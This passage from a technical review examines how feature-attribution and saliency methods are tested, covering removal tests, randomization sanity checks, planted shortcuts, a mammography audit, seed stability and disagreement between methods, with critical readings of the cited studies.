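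Using the neighbour average also made the rankings similar with and without retraining, so retraining was almost unnecessary. ROAD skips it, which cut the time for testing one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

Tests that agree can still be wrong, because they can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD are both biased towards blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) includes a result consistent with this. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method in a ROAR test, and the researchers suspected that its smooth maps were the reason. When they smoothed their own maps, the difference disappeared. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so the improvement must have come from the shape of the removed area. A compact hole removes a whole object,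 while scattered holes leave neighbouring pixels that a network can use to fill in what is missing.

### A breast MRI study of four removal rules

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much these settings matter for a medical classifier. Their transformer classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches from 116 test scans by making the patches black or white, setting them to the scan's lowest brightness, or masking them in the attention layers. Attention masking needs no filler because the transformer computes its output as if the patches weren't there.

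The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for a random ranking and four methods. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Ranking | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
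| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All four methods clearly beat the random ranking with attention masking, but none clearly does with black patches, where HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random. The black patches were far darker than anything in the test scans, so even randomly placed ones quickly lowered the model's confidence. Random attention masking lowered it much less, so a good ranking could lower it further than a random one.

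Poolpol and colleagues also found that the order of the two best methods, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM, changed with the removal rule. With attention masking, they tied over the full curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead over the first 30% of patches (0.110 against 0.117, where lower is better). Grad-CAM was ahead in the insertion test (0.637 against 0.621, where higher is better). The 95% confidence intervals overlap in all these comparisons, so the study doesn't establish which method is better.

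Another setting is whether a map explains one particular class. Grad-CAM's maps do, but a map of raw attention weights is the same for every class. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's area of 0.336 looks much better than the 0.407 for last-layer attention. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its area rose to 0.475, worse than plain attention and not far below random. They suggest that class-specific methods do better partly because their maps are made for the class the test measures. But the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, so the averaging may not explain the whole change.

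The classifier was right for only 57% of the test scans. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a faithful explanation has to describe a poor model as accurately as a good one. But the ranking of the methods may differ for other networks and kinds of scan.

### Soft masking of text

Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the order of the scores. Scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 get the same result as scores of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. In 2024 Zhao and Shan proposed two tests for language models that also take account of the sizes. Their tests mask words at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. In the sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. Otherwise the test replaces its embedding with zeros. The result is

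soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D) / D₀, or 0 if this is negative,

where D is the distance between the model's output probabilities for the full text and for the masked text, and D₀ is the same distance when every word is masked. A high value is good here, because it means that the kept words nearly reproduce the original output. The comprehensiveness test keeps the same word with a probability of only 20% and divides the resulting distance by D₀, so a high value is again good.

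Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. The expected number of words kept in the sufficiency test is the sum of the scores, so a method can do better just by giving higher scores. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while DeepLIFT kept 20 and had 0.087. Random scores did better because the model could read four times as much of the review.

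Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.04 average 0.34. If the target is 0.5, the right power is ½, because the square roots are 0.8 and 0.2. The test then keeps the same expected share of the text for every method, and each method's ranking of the words doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

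After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency of the nine methods on both language models tested. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, because random scores had a higher average than three methods on one model and two on the other. On short review sentences, they had the highest value of any method for one model. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the model needs more context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

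Their own method, Grad-ELLM, has the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, it leads only because of a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values are several times higher than on the other datasets. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM scores below several older methods on that model. The corrected test also still uses zeroed embeddings, which are unlike any input the model normally receives.

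### Running a removal test

Sarpong and Commey note that studies on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Since the settings can decide the result, an analyst should fix them before looking at any scores:

1. Target score. Measure the same output that the scores explain, for the same class. If possible, use raw scores for both, because a probability close to 100% can hide a large change. Compare class-specific maps with each other, and keep negative scores at the bottom of the ranking, because removing evidence against a class should raise its probability.
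2. Removal rule. Use at least two, including one that keeps the input close to real data, such as the neighbour average for photographs or attention masking for a transformer. If a method computed its scores with grey patches, don't test it only with grey patches.
3. Granularity. Remove units of the same size for every method, such as patches of 16 by 16 pixels or whole words, and repeat the test with another size. Smooth all the maps equally or none of them.
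4. Amount removed. Remove the same number of units for every method, and report the whole curve as well as the area. State where the curve stops.
5. Controls. Compare each method with many random rankings and, for images, with an edge detector. A copy of the map shifted to another part of the photograph is a useful extra control, because it makes holes of the same shape.
6. Uncertainty. Test many inputs and report confidence intervals for the differences between methods.

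If the top features beat the controls under several removal rules, that is good evidence that together they affect this model's output more than other features do. The result doesn't confirm the size of any single score or show which property of a highlighted region matters, such as its colour or shape. Most tests report an average over many inputs, so the explanation of a particular prediction can still be wrong.

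A poor result is harder to interpret, because the scores may be unfaithful, the input may contain the same evidence twice, or the filler may have hidden the effect of removing the features. To tell these apart, the analyst needs a case where the right answer is known, such as a network with randomised weights or a model with a planted shortcut.

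## Testing scores against known answers

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, randomizing the weights should therefore change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. The first randomizes the weights:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
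3. Do the same for the next layer, and continue towards the input until every weight is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by correlating the two rankings of the pixels.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 7 might be labeled 3, and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels. A method that fails either test can't help find a model's errors, because its maps look much the same for a good model and a useless one.

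### Which methods failed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero at each step on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed. SHAP was not tested.

The result depends partly on how the maps are compared. Structural similarity (SSIM) measures how alike two pictures look, from about 0 for unrelated pictures to 1 for identical ones. On this measure, Grad-CAM's maps of photographs stayed about as close to the original maps as did the maps from the two methods that failed.

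The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the scores kept their signs. Pixels ranked by absolute value stayed in a similar order, and a bird in one photograph remained visible in the map after several rounds of randomization. But when the signs were kept, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

This happens because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Suppose two pixels of a handwritten digit are white (value 1) and the pixels around them are black (value 0). The slopes for the white pixels are 0.5 and 0.6 in the trained network and 0.7 and −0.9 in the random one. Multiplying by the pixel values leaves these numbers unchanged and gives every black pixel a score of zero. If the display drops the signs, both maps show the digit.

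Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A network's architecture alone can make a map show edges. If a network slides a single random pattern detector over a picture, all the pixels in an even area get the same slope, while pixels near an edge get different ones. The outlines in a map can therefore come from the photograph and the architecture, without any training.

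### Objections to the randomization tests

Passing these tests proves little, since a program that outputs new random noise each time would also pass. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomized all the weights of a simple network trained on synthetic images, and every method in its comparison passed, so the test could not show which was best.

A method can also fail the test when its map is correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a correct map for the trained network highlights the object. The random network's map may highlight it too, because all the edges are there, and the method then fails because the two maps look alike.

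The paper's revised test uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another the shape. A good method should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps should differ visibly from a random network's. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, so in at least some settings guided backpropagation does respond to what a network has learned. According to the paper, these checks give no reason to prefer either method.

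In the layer-by-layer version, when only the top layers are random, the lower layers still detect the same edges and parts, so even a faithful map may look somewhat like the original. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) critiques this version.

### A white marker in the corner

A planted shortcut allows a more specific test, because the analyst knows where the evidence is. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small network to tell cats from cars, using 300 photographs of each. He put a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every car photograph used for training. He trained a second network on the same photographs without the square. He then counted how often the highest point of each map fell inside the square's position.

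| Network | Test photographs | Accuracy | Gradient peak in the corner | Grad-CAM peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The accuracies confirm that the second network in the table relies on the marker. On marked photographs, both methods identified the marker as important to that network nearly every time, and neither did so for the network that had never learned to use it.

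The clean photographs are harder to interpret because the corner is empty. Birchfield counts the 92% in Grad-CAM's favour, as a sign that it detects the shortcut even when the marker is absent. That is fair if the question is which areas affect the network's output, since painting the corner white would change it. An empty corner can also be evidence for "cat" if the network has learned that cars have markers. But people usually take a bright patch to mean that something in that part of the photograph supports the class, and in a clean photograph of a car, the empty corner doesn't support "car".

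The position of the peak can't tell us which of these readings is right. The comparison of 92% with 56% also doesn't show that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the gradient, because only the marked photographs have a known answer, and nobody knows how many clean photographs should have their peak in the corner. The demonstration is also small, comes from lecture notes written with AI assistance, and uses one conspicuous marker that never moves.

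### Shortcuts the examiner does not know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the examiner, unlike Birchfield, doesn't know where to look. They added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network a shortcut network if it then moved more than 85% of those images to the shortcut's class. A normal network moved fewer than 10%.

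The table gives the SSIM between maps for the hand X-rays with the hospital tag. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged X-rays, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged X-rays, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
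| Shortcut network and normal network, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows the usual test, where higher is better, and guided backpropagation did best. The second row shows false alarms. All four methods partly highlighted the tag even for a network that ignored it, and guided backpropagation highlighted it most. This is consistent with Birchfield's 0%, because he recorded only the highest point of each map, while SSIM compares whole maps.

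The third row represents an examiner who has only untagged X-rays. A high value means that the shortcut network's maps look normal, as they largely did for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, the similarity was weak by the study's standard, so the maps did change. But an examiner usually has only one of the two networks. Even an examiner with both could not tell from a difference between the maps what caused it, and would need to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ to judge its size.

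With the blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the examiner knew what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut network a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts, while people who saw only its predictions gave it a 4.

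The researchers conclude that saliency maps can confirm a visible shortcut that the examiner already suspects. The examiner should use images that contain the shortcut and generate maps for the class the shortcut points to. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may detect shortcuts the examiner does not suspect.

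An examiner who doesn't know about the marker could still notice a pattern across many images, such as maps that peak in the same empty corner of most photographs, as in Birchfield's demonstration. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) automates the search for such patterns. It divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attributions over a whole dataset and tests whether the rankings differ between models. The method suits shortcuts with a fixed position better than a tag that could appear anywhere.

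### Synthetic benchmarks

Other recent work builds datasets with known answers. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Unlike in an ordinary photograph, the background carries no information about the class, so highlighting it is an error. The shape's outline is only an approximate answer, however, because a network could tell a square from a circle by a single corner.

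*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model. Only the second set can serve as the known answer when testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The framework uses synthetic data in which researchers can change one feature without creating an off-distribution input, so they can measure what that feature contributes to the model's output.

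*Hide and Seek* (2026) trains 11 classifiers on images of which 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% contain a coloured block that reveals the class. As the share rises, the classifiers rely more on this shortcut and less on the real content of the images, so the scores for that content should fall. This test is more demanding than checking one extreme case, but a high correlation over the 11 steps is only modest evidence, because anything that changes steadily as the share rises will correlate with the classifiers' reliance on the block.

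For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a 2021 protocol by Bastings and colleagues. The analyst plants a word as a shortcut, confirms that the classifier uses it and checks whether an explanation method ranks it near the top in importance. Each method's performance depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset, so a result from one planted word may not hold for another.

### Changing features inside a language model

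Researchers can also change a feature inside a model and measure the effect. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. The features in the experiment are the entries in this list, each of which ideally stands for a single recognizable concept.

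The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They computed SHAP values for the probe and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. Then they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects for 116 features. Asterisks mark the correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

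| Scores | Agreement on size | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |

SHAP values agreed moderately with the size of the effects, but the study detected no agreement on their direction. The SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, so this mismatch doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe. The study measured the effects in GPT-2, which may not use a feature to choose its next word even if that feature helps a probe predict sentiment.

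The averaging is probably a larger problem. The probe's own weights agreed with the direction of the effects, so there was something to find. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is

weight × (mean in the explained sentences − mean in the background sentences).

The explained sentences and the background sentences come from the same collection, so a feature's mean is almost equal in both sets and the sign of the difference is largely chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and a mean of 0.51 in the explained sentences. Its average score is 0.02 if its background mean is 0.50, but −0.02 if another random background has a mean of 0.52, although the probe hasn't changed.

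Scores for single sentences avoid this cancellation. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested them by switching features off in 100 sentences. Among features active in the sentence, the scores correlated weakly but positively with the direction of the effect, averaging 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the other. The averaged scores correlated negatively in the same test.

The study also used 100 pairs of sentences in which the researchers had either added a clause that expressed a sentiment or deleted the only word that did. They checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to features that the edit had changed than to randomly chosen others. For additions, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. For deletions the figure was 52%, barely above chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features by small amounts. Another likely reason is that the deleted word's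 features are inactive in the edited sentence. An inactive feature is close to its usual value of zero, so it gets a small score.

### Agreement with expert marks

For medical images, the known answer is often a radiologist's outline of a lesion. The outline shows where the disease is, but not what the classifier used. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in an example with cancer, but their results in removal tests differed widely. For text, Sarpong and Commey report that methods that do well in automatic tests often fail to pick out the words that people marked as evidence.

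Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, examined what such agreement measures. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many lesions do. The audit tested three methods (Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion) on three networks, using 1,345 mammograms with cancer. A map scored a hit if its highest point was within 5 mm of the lesion. Grad-CAM hit 58% of the lesions in non-dense breasts and 44% in dense ones.

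A second measure, the lift, compares the average score per pixel inside and outside the lesion:

lift = log₂ (average score in the lesion / average score in the rest of the breast).

If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and gets 4% of the total score, its pixels score about twice as high as the others, and the lift is about 1 bit. A map with the same score everywhere has a lift of 0. Grad-CAM's lift was 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts.

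This gap could come from the method, the image, the classifier or the kinds of cancer in each group. Jaheen used a separate control for each possibility.

| Control | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A random point in the breast | Chance | Slightly more hits in dense breasts, so chance does not explain the gap |
| A map of small bright spots, made without a classifier | The image | Lift 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts |
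| Networks with random weights | Whether the gap needs training | No gap |
| Filling in the lesion, compared with filling in similar areas elsewhere | Whether the classifier relies on the lesion | Less reliance in dense breasts |
| Removal test with ROAD | Whether the map is faithful | High-scoring pixels mattered more than low-scoring ones in 94% to 99% of mammograms |
| Statistical adjustment for lesion type, size and other factors | The mix of cases | Grad-CAM's gap fell by 81% |

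Part of the gap therefore comes from the image, because lesions stand out less in dense breasts. Another part comes from the classifiers, which in dense breasts were worse at telling malignant lesions from benign ones and relied less on the lesion. If a classifier relies less on the lesion, a faithful map should give the lesion a lower score. The method would appear to have failed if that map were judged only against the radiologist's outline.

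The mix of cases had the largest effect. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in other breasts. Lift was 1.81 bits lower for calcifications than for solid lumps. After adjustment, the lift gap between dense and other breasts was close to zero for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. A gap of 0.56 bits remained for Occlusion, mostly from one of the three networks, but it was no longer significant when the adjustment could differ between methods.

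The adjustment may also remove a real effect of density. If dense tissue hides solid lumps, the cancers that radiologists find there will more often be calcifications, so the difference in lesion type would itself be a result of density. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density can't influence, a gap of 0.51 bits remained for Grad-CAM. The audit can't test the maps on cancers that dense tissue hides completely, because every mammogram in it contains a lesion that a radiologist had found.

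## Checking whether scores survive a rerun, a retrained model or another method

Analysts rarely know the right explanation for a model, but they can check whether the scores stay the same when something that shouldn't matter changes. Four kinds of change can alter a ranking, and the likely reason differs for each.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different ranking suggests |
|---|---|---|
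| The random sample that the method draws | Model, input, method | Too few samples |
| The input, very slightly | Model, method | A method or a model that reacts sharply near this input |
| The training seed | Kind of model, method, usually the data | Models that reach similar predictions through different features |
| The method | Model, input | Methods that answer different questions, or an error in at least one |

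Someone can also deliberately build a model whose explanations mislead, and these checks are not designed to detect that.

### Another random sample

KernelSHAP and LIME draw random samples, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far down a ranking this matters. They run a method 50 times on one prediction, draw a curve of each feature's scores over the runs, and compare the curves of two features:

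distance = 1 − (area the two curves share) / (total area they cover together).

The distance is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that all lie at least 0.9 apart from one another. The analyst can choose a different threshold.

Suppose missed payments score 0.30 on average over the runs and debt scores 0.20, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the distance is 0.81, so the order of the two features fails the test. Taking four times as many samples per run would roughly halve the standard deviation and raise the distance to 0.98.

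Conti and colleagues tested 50 predictions from each of four tabular datasets. For a random forest, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME for every prediction on two datasets, for 96% on a third and for 74% on the fourth, which contained heart disease records. On the first two, SHAP's sample was so large that its scores hardly varied. Since sampling noise shrinks as the sample grows, these results compare the methods only at the sample sizes used.

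A set of features can be reliable even if their order is not. On records of customers who might cancel a service, LIME's top six features were clearly separate from the rest in about 60% of predictions, but its top four were in only about 30%. An analyst could then report the six without ranking them.

### A small change of the input

Sengupta and colleagues add a little random noise to the input many times and measure how far the scores move:

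drift = average distance between the scores for x and the scores for x + noise

stability index = 1 / (1 + drift).

An index of 1 means the noise had no effect. But with an ordinary distance, the index depends on the units of the scores. If two scores of 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.30 and 0.14, the distance is 0.04 and the index is 0.96. In percentage points, the same scores give a distance of 4 and an index of 0.20. The scores therefore need a common scale before anyone compares methods or datasets. Conti and colleagues review other measures, which divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input or in the model's output.

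Sengupta and colleagues report an index of 0.99 for Integrated Gradients on a classifier of small photographs. On brain signals, motion-sensor data and electricity demand, the method's drift was close to 1, which gives an index of about 0.5. SHAP's drift on these three datasets ranged from 0.76 to 0.98. These figures are weak evidence about the methods because the same table includes a negative drift for one test of changed models, which is impossible for a distance, and because the method the researchers favour has zero drift by construction.

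Scores can change a lot because the model itself reacts sharply near that input, so the analyst should record the output along with the scores. In the earlier example of a unit with a threshold at 10, gradient times input jumps although the output hardly changes, so the method causes the jump. If the output had jumped too, unchanged scores would be suspicious.

### A model retrained with another seed

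Training usually involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights or the rows used for each decision tree. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Two seeds can produce equally accurate models that rank the features differently.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint that three independent researchers released in May 2026, contains a proof that no ranking can fully escape this problem. The proof concerns three properties:

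- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions, which concerns their sum.

The argument takes four lines:

1. Suppose salary has a larger score than bonus in one model, and bonus has a larger score than salary in another.
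2. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say salary.
3. A stable ranking then puts salary first for both models.
4. A ranking that is faithful to the second model must put bonus first, which is a contradiction.

The argument is valid, and the researchers verified it with Lean, a program that checks proofs. But its first line already contains most of the conclusion, since one ranking obviously can't describe two models that use their features differently.

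Each model's ranking can still be faithful to that model. Suppose one lender's model gives salary a weight of 0.7 and bonus a weight of 0.3, while another gives salary 0.3 and bonus 0.7. If the two features, on a common scale, are nearly equal for every applicant, the models make nearly the same predictions. Salary matters more in the first model and bonus in the second, so both rankings are right. The researchers accept this, and describe single-model rankings in published studies as faithful to those models but not replicable.

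Retraining therefore tests whether a feature's importance holds across models, while a SHAP chart describes only one model. This test matters when someone wants to say that salary is the more important feature in general, or expects the same explanations from next year's model.

### How often rankings change

To measure how often equally good models disagree, which the proof doesn't show, the researchers trained 20 tree-based models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. They looked at pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 and counted a pair as unstable if at least 3 of the 20 models (more than 10%) ranked the two features in the less common order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one unstable pair.

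This finding is much weaker than the claim in the preprint's introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets. The unstable pair may be two features near the bottom of the ranking that hardly affect any prediction. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could be unstable. An unstable pair appeared in 35% of the datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the others.

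The researchers call 68% a lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is only just above 10%. But chance can also make a pair with a lower true rate meet the cutoff. A pair with a true rate of 5% reaches the cutoff of 3 models out of 20 about 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 30 such pairs, varying independently, would count as unstable about 90% of the time.

Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a dataset of breast tumours with 30 measurements each, two measures of size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and flipped 2% of the time. In a set of real loan records, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

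The researchers also used the tumour data to separate the effect of retraining from sampling noise. They applied KernelSHAP to one neural network 20 times with different background rows, and then to 20 networks trained with different seeds.

| What varied | Unstable pairs, out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 rows | 11% |
| Background sample of 200 rows | 4% |
| Trained network | 87% |

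A larger background sample reduced the sampling noise, but it can't remove a real difference between networks. The 87% may overstate the effect of the seed, because the preprint's experiments generally split the data into training and test sets differently for each seed. With tree-based models, 37% of pairs were unstable when the split varied and 23% when the researchers kept the data fixed. Once they also turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, 50 tree-based models with different seeds gave identical rankings. The rankings matched because nothing random was left, and new training data could still change the order.

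Explanations of single predictions can change too. In a simulated lender's dataset with five correlated kinds of income, the researchers compared 25 models on 6,602 refused applicants. For 43% of these applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on the model.

The same happens with text. Across 50 tree-based models that classified newsgroup posts by their words, the highest-scoring word was unstable for 60% of the posts. For language models, the preprint has only a small test with attention weights. The researchers trained five versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and 14.5% of the neighbouring word pairs they checked had an unstable order. The flip rate for "not" and "bad" was 40%, but the rates in this test appear to count pairs of models that disagree, rather than individual models. If one of the five models orders the two words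 differently from the other four, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, which gives a flip rate of 40%.

### Testing for a tie

With several retrained models, an analyst can check whether the average difference between two features stands out from the variation between models:

Z = |mean difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of models).

Suppose salary scores 0.02 higher than bonus on average over 25 models, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1. Then

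Z = 0.02 / (0.1 / √25) = 0.02 / 0.02 = 1.0.

This is below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the analyst should report a tie. The 95% interval for the mean difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.06 and includes zero. The 25 models don't provide enough evidence to rank the two features, which may still differ in importance. If the true difference is 0.02, Z would reach 1.96 with about 96 models.

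A Z above 1.96 can show which feature scores higher on average over many models, but a single retrained model may still rank the two features the other way. If the mean difference were 0.04, Z would be 2.0 and salary would rank first. But the difference would be only 0.4 standard deviations, so about 34% of single retrained models would put bonus first, assuming a normal distribution. The preprint gives a limit of about 2.5% for such pairs, which contradicts its own formula, because the formula divides Z by the square root of the number of models before converting it into a flip rate.

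An analyst who tests every pair of features needs a stricter threshold than 1.96. Thirty features form 435 pairs, and if all of them were truly tied, about 22 would exceed 1.96 by chance.

### Another method on the same model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used feature-importance methods. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

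The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. For example, one explanation of a loan decision gives missed payments +0.12, debt +0.06, employment −0.03 and age +0.01. Another explanation of the same decision gives missed payments +0.9, employment +0.5, debt +0.4 and age +0.1. The table compares their top three features, or all four where stated. The last column gives the average result if the order and signs of the features were random in both explanations.

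| Measure | What it counts | Result | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features in both lists | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same position | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same position and same sign | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order of all four | 0.80 | 0 |
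| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of the four in the same order | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The same two explanations have perfect agreement on one measure but only one-third agreement on two others. A study that reports "agreement" therefore has to name the measure and give the level expected by chance.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on a collection of news texts, a set of photographs and two tables. One table held seven features of criminal defendants, and the researchers trained a neural network to predict a risk score from them. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that they ranked the features in partly opposite orders. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but these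 two pairs agreed poorly with each other.

Feature agreement was higher than most of the other measures on this table, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. On the news texts, they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, and most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1.

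The photographs gave both extremes of agreement. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same image regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on the size of the units scored, but their comparison can't confirm this because the methods changed along with the units. The text model was an LSTM and the image model was a ResNet-18. Both are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

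Two methods can give different scores without either having failed, because they can measure different things even when both satisfy completeness. The analyst should first check that both methods explain the same output, with the same units and baseline, and then decide which one suits the question.

Practitioners seldom had such a procedure. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies (24 according to the paper's introduction). When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time if it was one of the two methods, and gradient times input only 7% of the time. They often cited the method's theory or publication date, or a better match with their intuition, which is evidence that an explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful to the model.

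The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule or no way to resolve disagreements. It comes from the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work and explained how they handled it. Seven relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The finding is a useful warning, but the sample is too small to establish how common such responses are among practitioners.

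### Why agreement does not prove faithfulness

A method that ignores the model can pass every check in this section. Sengupta and colleagues included an explanation that gave the same constant scores to every input, which made it perfectly stable, but the features it selected were useless for prediction. Gradient times input had poor stability over time, with an index of 0.21, yet its top features explained 87% of the variation in the outcome. Usefulness for prediction isn't the same as faithfulness to the model, but the constant scores are clearly unfaithful to any model whose features differ in importance. Conti and colleagues note that their own measure reaches its maximum for any method that always returns the same distinct numbers, however wrong they are.

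Agreement between methods is stronger evidence if the methods could have failed in different ways, but they often share a weakness. In the earlier saturated-function example, the gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad all give scores at or near 0, while Integrated Gradients gives 1. A majority vote among the four would reject the only score that measures what the feature contributed.

Shared settings have the same effect. If LIME and KernelSHAP both replace missing image regions with grey, both may give a high score to a region because the classifier reacts to grey patches. Repeating the analysis with another filler would be a better check than adding a third method that also uses grey.

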